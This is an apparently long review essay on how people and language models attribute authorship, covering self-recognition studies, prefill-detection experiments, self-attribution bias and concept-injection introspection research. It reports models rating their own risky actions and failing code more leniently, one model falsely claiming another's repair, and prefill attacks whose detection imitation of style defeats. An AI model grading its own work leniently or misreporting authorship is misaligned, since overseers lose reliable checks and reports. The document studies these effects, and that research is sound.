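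When other participants had to list only their partner's answers, they made about twice as many source errors as people listing their own. Hollins and colleagues attribute this to memory rather than generosity. People remember their own answers better, so those answers come to mind more often and end up on the wrong list. People also tend to credit their partner with answers that nobody gave, which psychologists call the "it had to be you" effect. A likely reason is that the false memory includes no trace of having thought of the answer.

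Working on someone else's idea makes people more likely to misremember it as their own. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark had people improve some of the ideas from an earlier session. Improving someone else's idea doubled the rate at which people recalled it as their own a week later. The effect was the same whether they had improved the ideas for their own use or for an older adult's, so personal relevance did not explain it. One source-monitoring explanation is that improving an idea leaves traces of effort much like those left by coming up with it.

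### Ideas from a chatbot

People who write with a chatbot are constantly telling their own words from the chatbot's. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 184 participants remembered afterwards who had contributed what.

1. They came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. For half of the problems they had to take the ideas from a chatbot.
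2. They wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot for half of them.
3. About a week later, they read their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

The table shows Zindulka and colleagues' estimates of how often people were right about the idea.

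| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |

When people had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea, they wrongly claimed the idea as their own 62 per cent of the time, more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also attributed 36 per cent of their own ideas to the chatbot when it had written the sentence.

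The formulas from the word game give rough estimates here. When people had written the sentence themselves, they remembered the source of about 30 per cent of the ideas, and when they guessed, they answered "mine" 89 per cent of the time. When the chatbot had written it, they remembered about 43 per cent and guessed "mine" only 37 per cent of the time. These estimates assume that people remember the source of their own ideas and the chatbot's equally well, which may not be true. But the large change in guessing suggests that people worked out who had the idea from who seemed to have written the sentence. The test encouraged this by showing them the sentence but not the original idea.

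Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences. Zindulka and colleagues did not include a human partner, so the experiment does not show that people confuse their own contributions with a chatbot's more than with another person's. The experiments on unconscious plagiarism suggest that people would make similar errors with either.

### Showing a model its own writing

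A language model that reads a text it wrote in another conversation has less evidence of who wrote it than Zindulka's participants had. Conversations do not change the model's weights, and the activations from that conversation are gone, so it has no memory of the details or effort of writing the text. It can only judge whether the text looks like something it would write.

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng showed each model two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and asked which it had written. Several models did better than chance, and the researchers linked this ability to models' tendency to prefer their own summaries. In the same year, Tim Davidson and colleagues tested self-recognition with security-oriented methods. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the findings of Davidson's team as pointing to an absence of self-recognition.

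A more detailed study of a single small model helps to explain the disagreement. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (Nina, not Arjun; 2024) studied a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The model's texts were often longer than the comparison texts, and it used length as a clue, so they cut all the texts to the same length. After that, the model could still tell its own writing from people's, but mostly not from other chat models'.

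They then showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a person's text for the same task. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The chat model scored 57, 61 and 66 per cent on three collections of texts, and 52 per cent on a fourth, which was not significantly better than chance. The base model, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, scored between 48 and 51 per cent.

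Bai and colleagues set a harder task, because all the texts came from chatbots. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. Each model then read all 1,000 texts of each length and judged whether it had written them. On average, the models were right 82 per cent of the time for the shorter texts and 72 per cent for the longer ones. A model that always answered "no" would have been right 90 per cent of the time.

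These figures make the models look worse than they may be. If a model recognised its own texts as well as Clara recognises her words, it would claim 64 of its own 100 texts and 324 of the other 900. It would judge only 64 per cent of the 1,000 texts correctly, even though it would claim its own texts at a higher rate than the others. Bai and colleagues also used F1, a score that balances how many of its own texts a model recognises against how many of its claims are correct. No model reached 30 per cent, but a model that did as well as Clara would score only 26 per cent.

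The models' biases varied widely. GPT-5, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek almost never claimed to have written a text, while GLM claimed nearly half of them. GPT-5's written reasoning included the remark that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". A model that follows this rule will deny writing nearly everything, even if it has some ability to recognise its own work.

When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10 to 11 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. For the longer texts, they chose the GPT and Claude families 97.7 per cent of the time, although these families had written 40 per cent of the texts. In the written reasoning that Bai and colleagues examined, models often associated good writing with these families. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained a phrase of the form "not merely X but Y". The text was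 by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in these texts. The reader who assigns a statement to a left-wing newspaper makes the same kind of inference, and will also be wrong when the assumption about the source is wrong.

The list also required models to identify their own names. GPT-5 sometimes treated "gpt-5" as a fake name, reasoning that no such model had been released. But nine of the ten models could reliably name their own family, so confusion about names explains only some of the errors.

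The two studies' results are therefore more compatible than they first seem. Ackerman and Panickssery found that one chat model could tell its own writing from people's modestly well, but had little ability to tell it from other chat models'. Bai and colleagues tested only whether models could tell their own writing from other models', and strong biases may have hidden any ability they had. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

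Models are better at recognizing their own writing when it is next to somebody else's. In a 2025 study, *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had six models write stories, altered part of each story with the same or another model, and asked the original model which part had changed. Across 36,000 stories, the models did better than chance. They did worse with longer stories and had the most trouble locating changes near the beginning or end.

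A model might be able to do this task without recognising its own writing, since any attentive reader might notice a change of style in the middle of a story. A better test of self-recognition would also give the stories to equally capable models that had written neither the original nor the change. If the original author found the changes more often than those models did, it would probably be using some knowledge of its own writing.

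### Surprise, style and a direction for "self"

A model's own text tends to be more probable under the model than other text, because the model chose each token according to its own probabilities. In one of Ackerman and Panickssery's collections, picking the more probable text would have correctly identified the model's own in 99 per cent of the pairs where the other text was written by a person. In a typical pair, the log-probabilities differed by about 2.2 nats per token.

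The model does not seem to have relied on surprise to recognize its own text. If it had, it would have claimed its text more strongly the less surprising that text was compared with the other, and the correlation between surprise and strength of claim would have been negative. In that collection the correlation was only −0.04, and the largest in any comparison was 0.16, which is in the wrong direction. The model would have done better in most cases if it had relied on surprise.

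Low surprise may still affect how a model rates a text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Wataoka and colleagues that traced models' preference for their own writing to this kind of familiarity. A model could rate a text highly because it is unsurprising, without judging who wrote it. Similarly, people can prefer a tune they have heard before even when they don't remember hearing it.

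The evidence for style comes partly from the length of the texts. The chat model and the base model both used length to judge which text in a pair was their own, but the chat model correctly chose the longer text, while the base model wrongly chose the shorter one. So the chat model seems to have learned something about how it writes. Ackerman and Panickssery think it learned this in post-training, which fits G. and Lindsey's argument that pretraining does not reward a model for recognising its own output. However, the base model's failure is not conclusive, because base models are worse at answering questions of any kind.

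Ackerman and Panickssery also looked for a representation of authorship inside the network. They took 290 pairs of texts that the chat model had judged correctly and subtracted the average activations for people's texts from the average for the model's own. This gave them a direction, a pattern that can be stronger or weaker in the activations, and they then tested its effects.

- When they added the pattern about halfway through the network as the model answered, it claimed almost every text. When they subtracted it, the model denied almost every text, including those it had written.
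- When they removed the pattern altogether, the model's claims fell from about 50 per cent of texts to under 30.
- When they added it only to the activations for a text the model was reading, and left the answer alone, the model became more likely to claim that text.
- When they added it during an unrelated yes-or-no task, it had no effect at that point in the network, so it does not simply make the model agree.

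In one test, they asked the model who had written a news report about election lawsuits. It suggested a journalist, but with the pattern added, it answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

This shows that a pattern inside the network can control claims of authorship, but not that the pattern represents authorship. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. These results fit a pattern that represents "this sounds like a helpful assistant" about as well as one that represents "I wrote this". The first reading would also explain why the model had trouble telling its writing from that of other chat models, which had similar training. The pattern made the model use words such as "I" and "my" more readily, so it may connect the style of an assistant with the model's representation of itself. If so, the two explanations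 are compatible, because the model would first recognise the style and then claim authorship on that basis.

Testing a model on famous passages could show whether it uses low surprise or style to recognize its own words. The opening of the United States Constitution appears so often in training data that it should be highly predictable to a model, yet it sounds nothing like a chatbot. A model would mistake the passage for its own if it relied on low surprise, but not if it relied on style.

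Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking in a conversation more from the style of the text than from its label.

### Going easy on one's own work

A model may treat its own work differently from other work even if it does not claim to have written it. This matters because developers often ask a model to check its own code or decide whether its actions are safe.

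Khullar and colleagues had ten models rate the same actions in different settings. In one, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In another, it appeared in the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model acted and rated the action in a single response. Models often judged an action more correct or less risky when the format implied that it was theirs, a tendency Khullar and colleagues call self-attribution bias.

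In one test, GPT-5 wrote fixes for software faults and rated how likely they were to be correct. When the fixes came in a user's message, a randomly chosen working fix had a 99 per cent chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one. The chance fell to 92 per cent when GPT-5 rated the fix in the turn after writing it, and to 89 per cent when it did so in the same response. Ratings rose most for failing fixes, which are the ones a check most needs to catch.

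Some changes were extreme. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 when someone else proposed it, and 0 when the model had done it itself. Shifts toward harsher ratings were five to ten times less common. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

Telling a model explicitly that it had written something made little difference. Ratings of the same code usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the message credited the code to the model, to another model or to nobody. The code's position in the conversation and its real author mattered much more. When the experimenters placed another model's code in the model's earlier turn, the bias was usually much smaller or absent. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, distinguished GPT-5's good fixes from its bad ones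 just as well in its own earlier turn as in a user's message.

GPT-5 noticed the faults when the code came from a user, so whatever led it to make the mistakes can't also have left it unable to see them. The pattern also rules out the explanation that GPT-5 stands by whatever appears in its own turn because people in its training text usually defend what they have just done. If that were so, it should also defend another model's code in the same position.

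Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognise their own answers in some way. If so, they do not always report it. GPT-5 almost never claimed its own texts in Bai's experiment, yet it was lenient towards its own code. The two tasks differ, because the code was still in the conversation where GPT-5 wrote it, while Bai's texts came without any conversation history. But a model that denies having written a text may still treat it as its own, so asking the model is not enough to find out whether it does. The same leniency appeared in some tests in which models rated risky computer actions they had not chosen, so an action's position in the conversation can sometimes be enough to cause it.

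Developers may miss the bias if they test a model's judgment only on a fixed set of examples from other sources. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action into a new conversation before asking the model to rate it, which largely avoids the bias.

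## When words are placed in a language model's own turn

A model has more evidence about who wrote a text if it is still in the conversation where the text appeared. That evidence includes the question, the earlier turns and the text's place in the model's own turn, but no record of who chose the words.

The program that draws each token is outside the network and passes back only the token, so the activations are the same as if a developer had typed it. Companies that run these models rely on this to avoid repeating work. When two prompts begin with the same tokens, the companies store the computations for that part and reuse them. Gu notes in a Stanford course paper that this does not change the model's behaviour.

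A language model's closest equivalent to the brain's copy of a motor command is the set of probabilities it computes for the next word. These probabilities are the same whether the program then samples the next word from them or a developer types one in, so the model has to infer where the word came from.

### Tea, coffee and bread

Suppose someone asks a model to name something from the kitchen, and the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.3 and "bread" 0.0001. Their surprisals are about 0.5, 1.2 and 9.2 nats. If a developer types "bread" in the model's turn, the word stands out, but "coffee" would not, because the model would have written it in three conversations out of ten.

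How strongly a model should suspect that someone else supplied "bread" depends on how often people supply words. Suppose they pick at random from 1,000 words, giving each a probability of 0.001. A person is then ten times as likely as the model to choose "bread". If people supply half of all answers, there is a 91 per cent chance that a person supplied this one, but if they supply one answer in a hundred, the chance is only 9 per cent. A model that takes tampering to be rare should therefore accept even a very odd word as its own. If it learns that tampering is common, it should disown more words, even though a few of them will be its own.

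Longer passages are easier to judge, at least in principle, because small surprises add up. If each token of text written by someone else is half a nat more surprising than the model's own would be, 20 tokens add 10 nats, more than the surprise of "bread".

Models react to such differences. G. and Lindsey had five chat models read answers that they and the others had written. Each model's predictions about what came next were most certain (had the lowest entropy) when it read its own answers. Models with about 2 billion weights and models without post-training showed essentially no such advantage. When G. and Lindsey altered a model's activations to imitate a more surprising word, its next predictions became less certain. But when they asked a model whether someone had prefilled its answer, its reply did not depend on the activations that track surprise. Apparently, a model can react to unfamiliar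 text without using that reaction when it reports who wrote the text.

### The role label

The marker that opens the assistant's turn is a more obvious clue. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the developer's instructions, and asked 25 open models who had written it. Seven models attributed the text to themselves when it was in their own turn. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in its own turn and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere.

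In 13 of the 25 models, the activations for a text in the model's own turn differed clearly from those for the same text in the other two places. These 13 included all seven models that recognised their messages. Li and colleagues then edited the activations of six of the seven. When they gave a text in the assistant's turn some of the activations it would have had in the user's turn, the models almost stopped claiming to have written it. The reverse edit made the models claim a user's message more often, though in some cases only slightly.

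The models did not need to have written any of these texts. The test measures whether a model follows the label, so a model with a perfect score would accept every prefill as its own. Noticing that the label is misleading takes a different ability. Because the wording was the same in all three places, the test also cannot show how models weigh the label against style, which Ye and colleagues found to matter more.

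### Prefilling everyday preferences

Wang and colleagues tested whether models notice when someone else has put words in their turn. They used 1,527 everyday questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games. They avoided harmful prefills because a model may refuse to continue a harmful answer without recognising that someone else began it.

1. Each model answered seven rewordings of every question. Wang and colleagues kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.
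2. They had the model write a passage in favour of one option, either its usual choice or the other one.
3. In a new conversation, they put the passage in one of three places. It could be unfinished reasoning before the answer, the unfinished opening of the answer, or a complete answer in an earlier turn, after which the user asked for a final choice.
4. The model continued from there, and GPT-5 judged which option it settled on.
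5. They asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier words. It had to reply "me" or "not me" at once, without reasoning.

A reply of "not me" about a supplied passage counts as detection. A final choice other than the option the passage favoured counts as resistance.

When supplied passages opposed its usual choice, Opus 4.5 detected 34 per cent of those in its reasoning, 35 per cent of those at the start of its answer and 9 per cent of those in an earlier turn. It never disowned an untampered reply. Wang and colleagues summarise such results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supplied passages that a model disowns and the share of its own replies that it accepts. For passages at the start of the answer, this is (35 + 100)/2, or 67.5 per cent. This score makes Opus's detection seem better than it was, because a model that always replied "me" would score 50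 per cent. Opus accepted about two-thirds of these passages as its own.

All of Opus's errors were false claims. People who hear voices tend to make the opposite error in memory experiments.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, detecting 89 per cent of passages in its reasoning and 66 per cent at the start of its answer. It wrongly classified up to 4 per cent of its own replies as not its own. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected almost none of the passages. These comparisons are rough, because each model had its own set of questions.

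Calling these passages foreign is odd, because the model being tested had written them on request. "Not me" is the right answer only in the sense that the model did not write them in the present conversation. They still differed somewhat from its usual answers, which seems to be how it detected them. When Wang and colleagues gave the model five of its ordinary replies to imitate, Opus's detection rate fell to 6 per cent for reasoning and to zero in the other two places. Sonnet's fell from 89 to 4 per cent for reasoning.

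### Detecting a passage and resisting it

Across models and conditions, balanced accuracy at recognising a passage as somebody else's was almost unrelated to resistance to following it (*r* = 0.08). The table shows how often recognition occurred without resistance, or the reverse, in Opus 4.5 when the passage opposed its usual choice.

| Where the passage was | Said "not me" but followed it | Said "me" but did not follow it |
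|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

In one case, the supplied opening recommended a weekend in the city, though Opus usually preferred one in the countryside. Opus continued with jazz clubs and cafés, moved on to birdsong and stargazing, and chose the countryside. It then said all the words were its own.

In the Claude models, detection depended mostly on style. When Wang and colleagues had other models reword the passages without changing the arguments, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. For a model that originally detected 10 per cent of passages, a factor of 4.7 would raise that to about 34 per cent. The odds less than doubled when a passage opposed the model's preference. Rewording made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, but it was more likely to disown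 a passage it disagreed with.

In all eight models, a passage that opposed the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance, by between 6.5 and 32, while rewording had little effect. This result is partly built into the measure, because a model that ignored the passage and answered as usual would count as resisting if the passage opposed its preference and as complying if the passage agreed with it. A model can therefore count as resisting without being aware that somebody else wrote the words.

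The difference was clearest when Wang and colleagues switched to ethical questions and statements about topics such as seeking power. Opus resisted 87 per cent of opposing passages in its reasoning, up from 49 per cent, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67 to 53 per cent. In one conversation, a supplied answer said that it was wrong to wake one's niece for school. Opus reversed the answer and said its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". It rejected the answer but treated it as its own mistake, much as a parent rejects an obsessional thought without attributing it to anyone else.

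Models can also claim text written in a style unlike their own. Wang and colleagues had passages rewritten as the speech of a seventeenth-century pirate. Opus disowned 93 per cent of them, but DeepSeek V3 claimed them all. The pirate voice may have led some models to treat the conversation as role-play rather than judge whose words they were reading.

### Asking differently

The wording of the question had a large effect. When Wang and colleagues let Opus reason before it replied, it detected 95 per cent of opposing passages in its reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 96 per cent, so few of these detections were lucky guesses. For passages in an earlier turn, balanced accuracy rose from near chance to about 70 per cent when they let it reason or described how prefills work. Opus detected fewer passages in every condition when they asked whether it had written every word, without mentioning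 prefill attacks.

They also tried warning Opus at the start of the conversation that someone might have inserted text, which raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points. But in untampered conversations, the warning also made Opus go back on its earlier answer 12 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. We would expect this from the "bread" calculation if the model treats tampering as common. Swiney and Sousa's participants were in a similar position when they heard that some of their thoughts might come from another person.

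Opus gave different reasons for disowning a passage depending on where the passage was. For passages in its reasoning, it mentioned an anomaly in format in 97 per cent of its explanations, mostly the visible tag that marked the start of the reasoning. For openings of answers, it mentioned style in 77 per cent and claims to experiences or preferences that it said it did not have in 57 per cent. For earlier turns, it mentioned in half of its explanations that the turn contradicted the choice it made later.

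These explanations may not give the real causes. Opus cited its lack of a sense of taste when it disowned an answer expressing a preference for chewy gummies, yet in an untampered reply it had recommended a ceramic mug partly for "the way it feels in your hands". The tag is also a doubtful explanation, because it appears in the untampered replies that Wang and colleagues print for comparison.

### When nobody asks

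In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took 198 existing conversations and replaced one assistant turn in each, usually with text from another model. They asked 14 models how likely it was that someone had inserted a given turn. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a randomly chosen replacement higher than a randomly chosen original about 80 per cent of the time. However, the tested models had not written the original turns either, so they had to find the turn that did not fit the others rather than recognise their own words.

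When Wang and colleagues asked the models only to continue these conversations, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 per cent of its replies. In one conversation about how to cope with a Holocaust denier, the replaced turn was about a piece of software called LangChain. When asked about tampering, Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance at 100 per cent, but when told only to continue, it gave advice about the denier and didn't mention LangChain.

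Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 raised the matter unprompted. In one case, the supplied turn had the assistant boast of identity theft, and Opus 4.5 objected that the earlier responses "are not things I would actually say". It may have been reacting more to the content than to its source, since it might have objected to the same boast even if it had written the boast itself.

In March 2026, Africa, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had been less favourable. Their paper, *Prefill awareness*, described the ability as shallow, rarely spontaneous and inconsistent across models and datasets, but made an exception for recent Claude models. All four researchers also worked on the later paper with Wang, so the two papers are not independent. The later paper calls the awareness of frontier models "substantial", which is fair for the Claude models under direct questioning, but its results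 on imitation and unprompted replies fit the earlier description better.

Recognition is also unreliable when the content is harmful. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found that ten open models described as intentional an average of 25.3 per cent of the harmful answers that prefills had led them to give.

### Successes, failures and hidden tags

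A model may also judge authorship by how well the work turned out. Wang and colleagues had six models repair faults in real software, then reloaded the records of this work and asked models whether they had done it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful repairs than failed ones, which Wang and colleagues call success bias. After reading a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini claimed the repair as its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

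Success can be reasonable evidence of authorship if a model knows that it usually succeeds. But it is poor evidence when other models succeed about as often, and relying on it leads a model to disown its own failures. The model's reports would then be unreliable for finding out which of several systems had made a mistake.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error. It disowned nearly all the coding work it read, including most of its own successful repairs. The patient who attributed thoughts to Chris made a similar error, but patients usually disown only some of their thoughts, whereas Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost regardless of what it read. Much of the problem lay in how it responded to the question's wording, since its balanced accuracy rose from 54 per cent with the original wording to 86 per cent when the question explained prefills and listed signs to look for.

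Some models relied on clues that had nothing to do with how a message was written. Inspect, the software that ran these tests, stored an identifying code with each of GPT-5.2's messages. When Inspect reloaded a conversation, it sometimes added the code to the end of the message inside a tag. People reading the transcript on screen could not see the tag, but the models received it as text. Opus 4.5 correctly said it had not written one such message, explaining that it would not insert "hidden tracking data" into its replies. It would presumably have said the same about its own words if the software had added a tag to them.

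Removing the tags shifted Opus's answers by 24 percentage points in a set of chats and by about 9 points in the opposite direction on the coding work. A high detection score may therefore depend partly on how the experimenter's software saves conversations.

Such clues also matter for safety tests. In one, Wang and colleagues gave models 500 invented records of misconduct by an AI agent, such as sabotaging research, and presented it as the model's own to see whether the model would continue. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94 per cent of the time. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier actions in 88 per cent of cases. If a model stops because it recognises that it did not start the misconduct, the test is weak evidence of what it would do after starting by itself. But the researchers had no records of real misconduct by Opus, so they could not check whether it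 would disown its own actions just as readily.

### Newer models

All eight models in the preference test date from 2025 or earlier, and later evidence covers only parts of the question. Li and colleagues tested newer open models, but only on whether they follow the role label. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 identified at most 7 per cent of its own finished messages as written by an AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14 per cent.

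The preference test is difficult to repeat on the latest models because many no longer let developers begin an answer for them. Among the models tested in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 still allowed this, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not. This restriction does not by itself prevent developers from inventing a complete earlier turn, and Opus 4.5 was least likely to notice words it hadn't written when they appeared in such a turn.

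## When a concept is injected into a language model's internal states

An attentive reader could detect a prefilled word from traces it leaves in the text, such as an odd style or a stray tag. To test whether a model has access to anything beyond the text, researchers change its activations and leave the text unchanged. If they inject the concept of bread, for example, the word "bread" does not appear in the text, but the network is in something like the state it would be in if bread were the topic.

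### Adding "bread" to the activations

A network processes each token in a series of steps called layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Lindsey worked with these lists using a method he calls concept injection.

1. He gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer, just before the answer began.
2. He did the same for many other words and subtracted their average, which left a pattern specific to bread.
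3. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials.
4. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.
5. From just before this question until the end of the answer, he added the bread pattern to the activations at the same layer.

Real lists of activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose each had only three. If the activations for "bread" were (5, 2, 1) and the average for other words was (2, 2, 3), the pattern *v* would be the difference, (3, 0, −2). The injection replaces the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α is the strength, so at a strength of 2 it adds (6, 0, −4).

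### What would count as introspection

A model can say "I detect a thought about bread" without having detected anything, so Lindsey set four criteria for introspection.

- Accuracy: what the model reports about its internal state is true.
- Grounding: the report depends on that state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- Internality: this dependence runs through the network itself, and not through words that the model has already written and can read back.
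- Metacognitive representation: the network registers a fact about its own state before reporting it, instead of just turning the state into words.

A model that says it is a neural network is accurate, but its report isn't grounded if it is only repeating what it learned in training. The last criterion, that the model recognises the state it reports, is the hardest to test. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because that is now the most likely word. Its answer would be correct even though it hadn't recognised its state.

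For this reason, the yes-or-no part of the answer is more informative than the name. The bread pattern makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection to the claim that somebody injected a thought. The "yes" also counts only if it comes before the word. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal state, and then changed its answer. By then it could see the odd word in its own text, so the correction fails the internality criterion. Lindsey accepts that even an early "yes" is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

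### One success in five

Lindsey tested several Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed an injection before mentioning the word. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when he injected the concept about two-thirds of the way through the network at the best strength. He chose that layer after trying many, so the figure may be slightly too high.

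In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. The true false-alarm rate is clearly far below 20 per cent, but it could still be a few per cent, because a model with a 3 per cent rate would have about a one in twenty chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials.

Most of the failures were denials. Some denials still showed the concept's influence. For example, an injection of "ocean" produced "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." If the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the response. With "vegetables", the model answered that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and at still higher strengths it wrote gibberish.

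Lindsey tested whether the injection made the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also have claimed an injection so that it could talk about the injected concept, so he tried a version that invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected 18 per cent of injections. Random patterns were harder to detect, and at four times the usual strength the model noticed nine in 100.

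### Telling the injected word from the sentence on the page

Since the bread pattern comes from a model reading about bread, injecting it might make the model mistake "bread" for something in its text. To check this, Lindsey showed models an unrelated sentence and injected a concept only at that sentence's tokens. He then asked them either to say what word they were thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly.

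All the models answered both questions correctly at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. They could report the concept and still copy the sentence word for word, so the injection had not overwritten what they read. However, the first question calls directly for a word, so an impulse to say "bread" would be enough to answer it. The result is good evidence that the network keeps the two kinds of information apart, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the concept as injected. The result is also fragile, because the Opus models did much worse when he removed the instruction to answer immediately.

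### The habit of saying no

Pretrained models cannot do the detection task. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, before post-training, reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials with one and 42 per cent of trials without one. They also tested another open model, OLMo, at its published training stages. It still gave many false alarms after training on example answers, and began to tell the two kinds of trial apart only after training on pairs of answers, one better and one worse.

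Macar and colleagues then repeated this stage themselves with 5,000 pairs. The resulting model answered "yes" 14 percentage points more often with an injection than without. When they trained on only the better answer from each pair, the model answered "yes" more often without an injection than with one. The subject of the pairs made little difference, so the model apparently did not learn about introspection from their content.

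Post-training also seems to hide some of this ability. Models learn to refuse certain requests, and they often learn to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. At those rates, about 90 per cent of the model's "yes" answers would be right in an experiment where half the trials contain an injection, but about 92 per cent would be wrong if only one conversation in a hundred contained one.

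They also worked out part of the mechanism. Some components, which they call gates, are active by default and make the model more likely to answer "no". Earlier in the network, very many other components each respond weakly to certain kinds of disturbance. When enough of them respond, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes". Resetting the gates to their normal activity during an injection cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

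### A "yes" that does not reach the answer

A model may therefore deny an injection even though its activations contain evidence of one. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, studied this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They fixed the words of a conversation's first exchange in advance, injected a concept during that exchange, and removed it before asking the model about it. The model could detect the injection only from the activations stored during the first exchange, not from strange words of its own or an ongoing disturbance.

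By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. Researchers can apply the network's final step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would be most likely to produce if the computation stopped there. At around layer 60 of 64, "yes" was close to certain after an injection, but the last few layers reversed this.

When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. Nobody knows why the wording matters so much, but their other results count against the explanation that accurate information helps a model to introspect. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, was 70 per cent with the document and a true description of the experiment. It was 84 per cent with the same document and a false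 description, which said that they had retrained the model's weights, and also 84 per cent when they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and supplied meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, the document lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent.

The vague question is also easier, because a model can report that a concept is salient without detecting that it was injected.

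### Apples

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the original experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B claimed that a concept had been injected in up to 54 per cent of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". This was also the most common wrong guess from Llama 3.1 405B.

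The wrong guesses were common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the concept was. Partial access to the concept should have produced related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread". When simply told to name a word, Qwen outputs "apple" with a probability of 97 per cent.

The timing also suggests that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while correct ones came 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the answer began, the model reported detecting it about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the later layers. They conclude that the model detects that something is off without identifying what, and that the right word comes out later only because the continuing injection pushes the model towards it.

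Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about the concept than this suggests. They removed the injection, had Qwen choose from a numbered list of nine concepts, and read its choice from a layer near the end of the model. With one prompt, Qwen identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point.

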